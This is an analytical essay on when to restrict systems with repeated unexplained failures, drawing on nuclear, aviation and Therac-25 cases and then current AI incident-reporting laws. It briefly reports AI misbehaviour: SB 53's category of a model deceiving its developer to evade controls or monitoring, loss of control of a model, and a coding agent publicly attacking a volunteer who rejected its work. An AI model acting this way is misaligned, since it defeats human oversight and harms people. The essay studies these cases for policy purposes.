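The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts had so many unplanned shutdowns in 2013 that two of its indicators turned White. During a winter storm in January 2015, one of its safety relief valves failed to open properly. Inspectors found that another relief valve had malfunctioned in a storm two years earlier, and that the plant's operator, Entergy, had not recognised the problem. The NRC rated this finding White.

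Pilgrim had no Yellow or Red inputs, but its White indicators had been open for so long that the new finding was enough to move it to Column 4. The NRC announced the move in September 2015. The next month, Entergy said it would close the plant, mainly for economic reasons, and it did so in 2019.

With the same three White inputs, Pilgrim would have been in Column 3 under the 2023 rules and would be in Column 2 today. Whether Column 4 was an overreaction depends on how much weight the valve failures deserve. Entergy had missed one failure, and two years later a similar valve failed when the crew needed it. None of the three inputs was serious enough on its own to require a broad investigation, but together they were good evidence that Entergy was not learning from its failures.

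### When the NRC departs from its own rules

The NRC can make an exception and take more or less action than the matrix prescribes. A regional office must explain in writing why it wants the exception, the executive director must approve it, and the commissioners and the public must be told. Staff must then consider whether the rules need changing. Under the manual, an exception can change how the NRC responds to a plant, but not which column the plant is in.

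The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 exceptions between 2000 and March 2021, or about one a year. Seventeen increased oversight and six reduced it. Of the 17, which include renewals, 11 concern three sites: Indian Point, Davis-Besse and Salem/Hope Creek.

Many of the increases dealt with problems that the matrix covered badly or not at all. Indian Point and Vermont Yankee had contaminated groundwater, and a chemical reaction was degrading the concrete at Seabrook. At San Onofre, the number of allegations had risen sharply. Other plants had just recovered from serious problems, and the NRC did not want to return them to normal oversight immediately. It made several exceptions for these recovering plants before it wrote the extra monitoring after Column 4 into its rules, initially for one year.

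The six reductions had more varied reasons.

| Plant | Response under the matrix | What the NRC did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee, 2002 | Column 4 inspection | Column 3 inspection | Not public |
| Point Beach, 2005 | A separate inspection for a White finding | Waived it | An earlier inspection had covered the problem |
| Waterford, 2006 | Column 4 | Column 1 response | It judged the actual risk to be Green, despite a Red and a Yellow indicator |
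| Browns Ferry, 2010 | Column 4 | Kept it in Column 3 | It needed more time to inspect |
| Perry, 2013 | Column 4 | Kept it in Column 3 | The problems were confined to radiation safety for workers |
| Monticello, 2015 | Column 4 | Moved it to Column 2 | It found no sign of a wider decline |

Monticello shows how an automatic rule can go wrong. The Minnesota plant entered Column 3 in 2013 because of a Yellow finding, and in December 2014 it passed the inspection that closed the finding. But it also received a security finding above Green in the same quarter. Because the two findings overlapped, the rule for long-lasting problems required Column 4, even though the plant had just shown that it had corrected the original problem. The NRC saw no evidence of problems across the organisation, so it inspected the security finding separately and added an inspection of safety culture.

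Three of the six reductions, at Browns Ferry, Perry and Monticello, involved this rule, which is a fair argument for removing it. But the exceptions were not equally convincing. Inspectors had found that Perry's operator had not fully dealt with its problems, which is the situation the rule was meant for. At Browns Ferry, part of the reason was the NRC's workload, which has no bearing on the operator's record.

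The agency may also fail to use its discretion. Gavrilas relied on that discretion as the safeguard if a plant's White findings pile up, but the last recorded exception that increased oversight was for Palisades in November 2012. Staff would now have to notice the pattern, write a justification and persuade the executive director while the agency is trying to reduce its inspections. Under the old rule, the extra oversight started automatically, and anyone who thought it excessive had to argue against it.

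That seems the better arrangement for an AI system with unexplained failures. The developer and the hospital have reasons to put off a review, and the evidence will nearly always be incomplete. If the review starts automatically and someone senior has to sign a published explanation to cancel it, the review goes ahead when nobody acts. Reductions like Monticello's are still possible, and each leaves a record that can be used to improve the rule. Automatic shutdowns would be harder to justify, because a mistaken one could delay patients' care.

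### What the colours missed at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, everything the NRC measured at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, was Green. After the plant shut down in February to refuel, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water.

The NRC rated this finding Red, but only after the discovery. It kept the plant under its special process for troubled, shut-down reactors for about three years, then used exceptions to continue closer oversight until July 2007. The NRC attributes the damage to "long-standing underlying problems".

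Indicators count events such as unplanned shutdowns. The corrosion had not caused one, so a better threshold for shutdowns would not have helped. Someone had to inspect the lid to find it, just as someone has to reread the hospital's letters to find the errors that nobody reports.

Inspectors still often learn of serious problems from something that has already happened. Of the 84 findings above Green in Gavrilas's count, 65 per cent came from problems that became obvious on their own, inspections in response to events, follow-up of operators' reports, or samples that inspectors based at the plant chose to examine. This is a reason to be careful about cutting inspections because the indicators look good.

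### Chemical accidents

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a simpler system, the Risk Management Program, for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It has no equivalent of the five columns, but amendments to its rules have meant that a site's owner can have to carry out a root-cause analysis and hire an independent auditor after accidents. The EPA has changed these requirements several times since 2017.

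Sites must keep a five-year history of accidental releases that caused deaths, injuries, evacuations or significant damage. Harm is easier to verify than a colour rating, and an owner can't easily argue that a death was of low significance. But a system based on harm reacts late. If a worker finds a corroded tank just before it would have burst, nobody has been harmed, as with the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so the tank does not belong in the accident history. The programme covers part of this gap by requiring owners of the more hazardous processes to investigate near misses that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release.

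The auditor also has a different task from an NRC inspector in Column 3 or 4, who examines whether the operator has understood its problem and how far the problem extends. The EPA's compliance audit checks whether the site follows the programme's rules. It may expose skipped maintenance or missing training records, but it is less likely to help after an unexplained accident at a site that was following the rules.

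## Whether to keep a system running while the cause is unknown

Inspections and root-cause analyses can take months, and in the meantime somebody has to decide whether the system may keep running. The argument for restricting it has four steps:

1. Without a known cause, nobody can say under what conditions the failure will recur.
2. Repetition shows that those conditions arise in ordinary use.
3. The next occurrence may therefore do more harm than the earlier ones.
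4. Where that harm could be serious, the operator should restrict use until somebody finds the cause or contains its effects.

The first step is slightly too strong, because people sometimes learn the conditions under which a system fails before they learn the cause. If the hospital noticed that only letters from one scanner went wrong, it could stop using that scanner. But a pattern in four failures may be a coincidence, so relying on it would be risky.

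The second step is the reason to treat repeated failures differently from single ones. A combination of accidents that will never recur might explain one misfiled letter, but it is unlikely to explain four in nine weeks.

The third step depends on how much luck affects the harm an error causes. The hospital's system made the same error on all four letters, but one patient's tumour spread while another, who was already on a ward, was unharmed. The next error could also be harmless, so the step claims only that mild results so far don't limit how harmful the next error could be.

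In the fourth step, the operator judges the risk and may rely on containment instead of finding the cause. The history of the Comet airliner shows why the operator needs to do one or the other.

### The Comet's return to service

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on scheduled flights when the airline BOAC put it into service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, and an Indian court of inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of it. On 10 January 1954, another broke up in good weather near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services the next day.

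A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which handled certification of British aircraft, then considered what might have gone wrong. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) lists six possibilities: vibrating control surfaces, structural failure in a gust, faulty flying controls, metal fatigue, a burst cabin and an engine fire. The committee thought fire the most likely, and engineers made many modifications.

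Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, such as the pressure in a cabin on each flight. The committee worried about fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. In 1953, de Havilland had pressurised a section of cabin 18,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. No Comet had made a tenth as many flights.

The people who decided to resume flights knew they had no explanation. On 5 March, the Air Safety Board told the minister that nobody had found a cause that satisfactorily explained the Elba crash. It also could not rule out a cause common to the Elba and Calcutta crashes. It recommended normal service anyway, because "everything humanly possible" had been done. The chairman of the Air Registration Board wrote that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The minister gave permission, and flights resumed on 23 March.

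On 8 April, 16 days later, another Comet crashed near Naples, killing passengers and crew. It had been flying from Rome for about as long as the Elba aircraft and had reached about the same height.

Government engineers then put a complete Comet cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, starting at the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. These numbers differ widely, but the inquiry noted that identical structures under such high stress can vary in lifespan by a factor of at least nine.

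De Havilland's earlier test was misleading, at least partly because the company had first put the same section under twice its normal pressure. This stretched the metal around the windows slightly and relieved the stress there, so the section lasted much longer than a real cabin would. The inquiry concluded that cabin fatigue had caused the Elba crash. According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1955), the record of debates in Parliament, the inquiry could give no definite answer for the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage.

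The modifications failed because each one addressed a suspected cause, and the actual cause was not among them. None of them limited the harm if every suspicion was wrong. It is hard to see what could have done so on a normal flight, because a cabin that bursts at 27,000 feet destroys the aircraft. Flying with the cabin unpressurized would have avoided the danger, and government pilots flew a Comet that way in tests in June 1954. But an airliner designed to carry passengers above 35,000 feet has little commercial use if it has to stay low.

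More evidence was also still to come when flights resumed, because the navy had raised only part of the Elba wreckage. The front of the cabin reached the investigators on 15 April, a week after the Naples crash. By the end of August the navy had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft, far more than anyone had expected in March. Waiting is worth more when such evidence may still arrive, and an AI developer can often produce it by rerunning old inputs thousands of times.

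### Therac-25 and the guessed correction

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold it to 11 hospitals and clinics. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and making X-rays took a beam about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray equipment in place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier machines had independent hardware to prevent this, but AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

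Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed six overdoses from lawsuits and government records.

| Date and place | Injury | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | AECL engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Severe damage to the hip; the patient died of her cancer in November | AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure |
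| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Burns in a striped pattern, later surgery and minor disability | AECL said the machine could not have done it, and the hospital recorded "cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Paralysis, then death after five months | AECL suggested an electrical fault, but engineers found none |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler | Death after three weeks | The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the failure |
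| 17 January 1987, Yakima | Death in April from complications related to the overdose; the patient already had terminal cancer | AECL found a different software fault |

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL told users to check the turntable's position by eye before each treatment. It then changed the switches that sensed the position and some of the software. The company claimed that these changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, and told users to return to normal procedures. Yet its final report on the accident said the company could not be firm about the cause.

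AECL knew neither the cause nor whether its correction would work, which would have been a red flag on JPL's scale, but it acted as if the correction were certain. The company had also withdrawn a precaution that worked no matter why the turntable was in the wrong place, and replaced it with a change aimed mainly at the switches.

The claim about safety also misled the staff at Yakima. When a patient there developed striped burns, they considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety. A fix based on a guess can therefore make the next failure harder to recognise.

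AECL's engineers ran the machine at Tyler for a day without reproducing the error, and an independent firm ruled out an electrical fault. Because neither found anything wrong, the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. The second patient received his overdose four days later.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The software was setting magnets during those seconds and did not register part of the change. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to repeat the error, and AECL could reproduce it only after he explained that the typing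 had to be fast. An engineer who typed carefully would therefore never trigger an error that an experienced operator could trigger on an ordinary working day.

Checking the turntable by eye would probably not have saved the Tyler patients, because the turntable was in the correct position for electrons. The same check could have prevented the overdose in January 1987, when the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming. So a precaution that doesn't rely on a single guess about the cause can still miss other ways the same harm can happen.

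A better measure limits the harm directly. After the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed limit, independently of the software. The machine had previously needed three high readings in a row before shutting off, which took 0.3 seconds. Simulations suggested that the first Tyler patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, when a typical dose is around 200 rads. The new circuit probably still had a gap, because nothing measured the beam when the turntable was in the aiming position. Closing that gap required an independent check of the turntable, which a consultant had recommended in September 1985 and the Canadian regulator had requested in November, but AECL had not installed one.

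### Harmless failures and known causes

One objection to restriction is that many unexplained failures are harmless and never recur, so an operator that stopped for every one would get very little done. One therapist reported that a Therac-25 had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators pressed a key to proceed after such interruptions.

The argument excludes failures that have happened only once and failures that could not do serious harm. The results so far are not enough to show that a failure could not do serious harm. At Hamilton, the operator kept pressing the key because the display read "no dose" each time. The Canadian regulator later wanted these malfunctions to end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could proceed from five to three.

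The older Therac-20 is an even better example. At a training centre in Chicago, its fuses kept blowing whenever new students used it. A physicist there eventually traced this to the same software error that had killed the patients at Tyler. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits stopped the beam. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits, so anyone who judged the error by its effects on the Therac-20 would have wrongly called it harmless. JPL's rule of ignoring backups when it rates a failure's effect would have avoided this mistake.

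Explained failures can be more dangerous than unexplained ones. A known fault that kills one patient in a thousand deserves a stricter response than an unexplained one that delays a letter by a day. AECL could explain the Tyler overdoses within days. On 15 April 1986, it wrote to users telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable its switch with tape, so that treatments could continue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The machines were still treating patients nine months later, when another software fault caused the overdose at Yakima. In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart told users to stop routine treatment, and the restriction lasted until August.

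Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting individual software errors does not make a system safe. That is a good reason to restrict a system with a known and dangerous fault, but it does not justify more lenience when the fault is unknown. The practical benefit of knowing the cause is that the restriction can be narrower. AECL could disable one key because it knew what the key did, while an operator who doesn't know the cause may have to restrict every use that could lead to the same harm.

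### When stopping has victims too

The most serious objection to shutting a system down while the cause is unknown is that people depend on it, and the alternative may be worse. Boeing's 737 is a good test of this objection because it had two similar crashes in the 1990s and regulators never grounded the fleet over them.

On 3 March 1991, a United Airlines 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reported in December 1992 that it was not sure what had gone wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2001). On 8 September 1994, a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Both aircraft banked steeply as they prepared to land and hit the ground nose first.

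In *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), the NTSB concluded that the rudder in the second crash had moved as far as it could in the direction opposite to the one the pilots wanted. According to the findings as reproduced by the FAA (2022), the most likely cause was a jam in a valve that controlled the rudder. This was hard to prove. AVweb's *USAir 427* quotes Boeing's argument that a theory needs "conclusive" evidence before it can become the probable cause. The pilots' union held that some jams of this kind leave no marks.

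In March 2001, ten years after the first crash, the NTSB amended its report on that accident too. The amended report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), covers rudder reversals and the design of the same valve. According to the NTSB, Boeing had by then redesigned the valves and replaced them on all 737s operating in the United States.

The argument for restriction applied only after the second crash, because until then nothing had shown that the failure would repeat. But the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s* reports that airlines were using more than 3,000 737s, with one taking off about every six seconds. That is over five million flights a year. Even if 737s flew only half as often in the early 1990s, they made about nine million flights between the two crashes. By comparison, the Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by April 1954, or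 roughly 8,000 flights at three hours each.

If each 737 flight carried 80 people, the 132 deaths would amount to one per 5.5 million passenger journeys, approximately. If passengers had switched to a form of travel that killed one passenger per million journeys, grounding the fleet would have caused more than five times as many deaths as it prevented.

Such a comparison assumes that the past rate will continue, which an unexplained failure puts in doubt. Metal fatigue gets worse with every flight, so the Comet's record understated the danger to an ageing fleet. An AI system's record can also understate the danger if its users start giving it harder tasks.

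Airlines also had options between grounding the fleet and carrying on as before. The pilots' union pointed out that a 737 had enough control to counter a fully deflected rudder except at certain speeds and in certain configurations. Airlines could therefore have reduced the danger by flying approaches faster and training pilots to recover, whichever part of the rudder system had failed. The NTSB noted that suitable training was not yet available to either crew. The USAir pilots reacted in time, but the NTSB did not think anyone could have expected them to work out the right response during the emergency.

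The Therac-25 at Tyler treated more than 500 patients in two years. If all 11 machines were as busy, they treated about 4,500 people between the first overdose and the last, so roughly one in 750 received an overdose. That is a terrible risk if another machine is available, but taking it may still be better than leaving a tumour untreated. The decision in 1987 to stop only routine treatment presumably meant that patients with no alternative could still be treated.

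The hospital can make the same comparison for its sorting system, which misfiled four of 400 urgent letters. If clerks sorting by hand would misfile 12, switching the system off would triple the errors. If the hospital instead keeps the system on and has a clerk reread every letter labeled "routine", and the clerk catches three of the four errors, only one gets through. The hospital would miss this option, the best of the three, if it compared the system only with hand sorting.

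### When containment is enough

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's Logan Airport. NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* records that none of the 183 passengers or 11 crew were on board, and that the only injuries were minor and to a firefighter. Nine days later, a battery overheated on another 787, and regulators grounded 787s worldwide. The two batteries served different purposes, but both were lithium-ion. This case shows the third step of the argument clearly, because the first fire might have been far more dangerous if the aircraft had been over an ocean.

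AIN (2014), an aviation news service, reports that the first airline resumed flights on 27 April 2013, after Boeing had added containment to keep an overheating battery from endangering the aircraft. Nobody had yet established why the batteries had failed. In September 2014, Japanese investigators closed their inquiry into the second failure without finding a definite cause, though they suspected that low temperatures had contributed. The NTSB concluded that the Boston fire started with a short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells and spread to the others, but the cause of the short circuit still needs explaining.

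This mattered less for the decision to fly than it had for the Comet. Most of the Comet's modifications were meant to prevent the failure, so they were useless if the engineers had the wrong cause. Containment for a burning battery can work whether the fire starts because of the cold, a manufacturing defect or something nobody has thought of.

However, it has to withstand the worst fire the battery can produce, and Boeing had misjudged that before. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that the company's original safety assessment assumed a short circuit would make only the affected cell release gas and would not start a fire. Boeing gave no engineering justification for this assumption and had not planned for the possibility that it was wrong. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB criticizing the FAA for failing to identify the problem when it certified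 the aircraft. The original design therefore also had a limit on the damage, but that limit was only assumed. A convincing test of the new design would set all eight cells on fire.

Containment also doesn't make the failure any less frequent. Suppose a battery catches fire once in 100,000 flights and the containment fails once in every 1,000 fires. A dangerous fire will occur once in 100 million flights. If an unnoticed change makes the batteries catch fire ten times as often, dangerous fires also become ten times as frequent, even though the containment works as well as before. To notice such a change, the operator has to keep counting the fires that the containment stops.

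### Conditions for continued use

The four cases suggest that a system with repeated, potentially serious and unexplained failures should stay in use only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. A tested measure limits the harm that the failure can do.
2. The measure does not depend on a guessed cause.
3. Monitoring would reveal a recurrence.
4. A named person accepts the remaining risk.

The hospital could try to meet the first condition by having a clerk reread each letter that the system labels "routine". To test this check, it could add 60 urgent letters mislabelled "routine" to the clerks' pile without telling them which ones. Even if the clerks caught all 60, they could still be missing up to 5 per cent of such letters, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Since the system misfiles 1 per cent of urgent letters, up to one urgent letter in 2,000 might get past both the system and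 the clerks. The hospital would then have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

The calculation assumes that the clerks and the system make mistakes independently. If the scanner has cut off the page with the alarming symptom, a clerk who reads the same scan will miss it too. The clerk should therefore read the original letter, and the test should include letters with the symptom on the second page. A second AI model that checks the first would raise the same concern, especially if both read the same scans or learned from similar data. Safety engineers know this problem from hardware backups. In *The Therac-25*, a look back at the accidents 30 years later, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

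The Therac-25 failed the third condition badly. Its display showed no dose, or too small a dose, while it gave patients massive overdoses. AECL also did not tell users that the Hamilton patient had been hurt, so hospitals had less reason to suspect the machine when their own patients complained of burns. The hospital needs a check, such as the doctor's random sample, that works even when the system gives no sign of trouble. It should also record every error the clerks catch. Otherwise the second reading could hide a rising error rate, much as the circuits in the Therac-20 hid its software fault.

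The Comet met only the fourth condition. In giving permission, the minister relied on written advice from people who admitted they did not know the cause. A signature shows who is responsible and may lead that person to ask harder questions, but it cannot replace a measure that works. The person who signs should have the authority to stop the system and should not stand to lose money or miss a deadline by stopping it. The acceptance should expire on a set date, or at once if a failure gets past the containment.

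A system may meet the conditions for only some of its uses. If the clerks miss too many cancer referrals in the test, the hospital can sort those letters by hand and let the system handle the rest.

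## What current AI laws do about repeated failures

A hospital that meets none of these conditions can keep its system running unless somebody has the legal power to stop it. Even laws requiring developers to report AI failures are recent. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had one for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

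The EU's AI Act has two main sets of rules. One covers *high-risk* systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, and national authorities enforce most of these rules. The other covers *general-purpose models*, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which may pose "systemic risks", have extra duties (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). They can show that they meet those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of *frontier* models, the most powerful kind.

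| Law | What developers must report | Must they find a cause? | Does repetition matter? | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act: high-risk systems** | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | They must investigate | Only for a "widespread infringement", which has a shorter deadline | Evaluate the system, order corrections, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it |
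| **EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk** | Serious incidents | Companies that signed the Code must send a root-cause analysis | Companies that signed the Code must report related patterns and near misses | Evaluate the model, order corrections, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines |
| **California: SB 53** | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | No | No | Seek fines for breaking the law |
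| **New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027** | The same four kinds | No | Only for fines: a second violation of the law costs more | Seek fines for breaking the law |

None of these laws sets a number of failures that leads to a review.

### How the EU's rules would treat the four letters

If the hospital's sorting system is high-risk under the AI Act, only the misfiling that delayed a cancer diagnosis would be a *serious incident*, because it seriously harmed someone's health. The developer would not have to report the other three misfilings to the authorities, even though the system made the same error each time.

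The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, sets the reporting deadlines. A developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the hospital becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because a link between the system and the harm is enough, the developer must report the woman's case even if it does not know why the system wrote "routine".

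The developer must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But Article 73 has no rule for an investigation that finds nothing. Unlike JPL's procedure, it does not require anyone to sign for the remaining risk.

Article 73 protects some of the evidence by requiring a developer to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is weaker than Goddard's instruction to change nothing, because the developer does not need the authorities' permission. A routine weekly update is also arguably not part of an investigation, so it could replace the system that misfiled the letter without breaking this rule.

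A second duty to investigate causes applies even without a serious incident. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a developer that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to investigate the causes immediately, together with the hospital if the hospital reported the problem. If the developer has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Three harmless misfilings could be good evidence of a risk, but the developer decides whether they are.

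National authorities have strong powers once they know about a problem. They must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes what happens when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk:

1. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the developer to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
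3. If the developer does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.
4. Other countries and the Commission normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified.

An unexplained failure may not involve any breach of the rules. The hospital's developer could have done all the required tests and paperwork and still have a system that misfiles letters. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require measures to remove that risk. The EU can therefore restrict a system that nobody can explain, but it has no rule requiring an authority to examine a system once failures have accumulated.

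The closest thing to a rule on repeated failures is the shorter deadline for widespread infringements. But an infringement counts as widespread only if it breaks the law in several countries, and a misfiled letter is not in itself an infringement.

The Act's monitoring rules can cover harmless failures. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from the organisations that use them. The developer could include all four letters in this data, along with those from the other hospitals. But the data is meant to help the developer check its own compliance, and Article 72 doesn't set a number of failures after which the developer must tell anyone else.

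The hospital's system might also legally be a medical device. In that case, Article 73 requires its developer to report serious incidents only if they breach fundamental-rights law. Harm to patients comes under the EU's medical device rules, which are older than the AI Act. Those rules do cover repetition, because manufacturers must report a significant increase in minor incidents. The four letters could then count together.

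### When the EU's rules start

In July 2026 the EU delayed part of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

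The delay applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 20 and the rules that define a high-risk system, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 72, 73 and 79 are outside those sections, in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives 2 August 2026 as that article's start date. But the duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. Authorities can already use Article 79 on any AI system that presents a risk, although most of the requirements they would check the system against do not apply yet.

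### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Code of Practice is more demanding than the Act about causes. Companies that signed it must give the AI Office a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. They must also report any related patterns from their monitoring, including data on near misses.

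This is the best treatment of repetition in these rules, but it applies only after a serious incident. A company with 10,000 near misses and no serious incident would have no incident report to attach them to. The Code also lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report if they happen close together. This reduces paperwork and should help the AI Office see the connection, if it counts incidents rather than reports.

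The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. The Act also allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

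### California, New York and Illinois

Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

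Under California's SB 53, only one type of reportable incident can occur without harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report has to describe what happened and why it qualifies, but it doesn't have to give the cause. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to report. The law gives no agency the power to restrict a model because of an incident.

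New York's legislators first planned to define incidents by large-scale harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final RAISE Act instead uses California's definition, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can therefore be fined more for hiding a second incident, but the law adds no scrutiny when a developer promptly reports ten similar incidents.

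Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits take place whether or not anyone has reported a failure, so an auditor could find a pattern that no individual report would show, provided the developer keeps a full failure log and the auditor can read it.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these would pick up the incidents that matter. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, then applied them in order to ten incidents:

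1. Was AI a cause, and how confident can anyone be of that?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation even without confirmed harm? This covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? If so, assessors judge them together.
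5. Has it caused harm in a recognised category, and was the harm severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident has one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

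| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | It met the third criterion |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
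| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | A sign of wider risk, without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
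| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have given a warning but did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that mass-produced fake news with AI | Escalate | A pattern across borders with irreversible effects |
| A linked network of over 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | A pattern across borders with irreversible effects |

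The outcome for Grok and ChatGPT depended on the fourth criterion. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, so an assessor who judged each image separately would not have escalated any of them.

The results for these two incidents are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed the severity criterion once assessors grouped the individual cases, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on a numerical scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no method for combining scores across categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested on the team's judgement that the harm was severe overall.

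The test is useful for finding weak points, but it can't show how often real laws miss incidents. The team chose the ten incidents, applied its own criteria and had no independent answers to check its results against. It also did not apply the AI Act or SB 53 to the same cases for comparison. Its criteria determine whether an incident needs an international response, which is a much higher bar than whether one hospital should restrict one system, so the four letters would almost certainly be classed as "discard".

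The fourth criterion is also weak when failures are unexplained, because it groups incidents by root cause. Gomez and colleagues allow the shared cause to be technical, a capability of the model, or the context of use. Assessors may be able to identify the context before anyone understands the failure, so this criterion is more flexible than the EU's recurring-incident rule for banks. But if they can identify none of the three, they have no basis for grouping the incidents.

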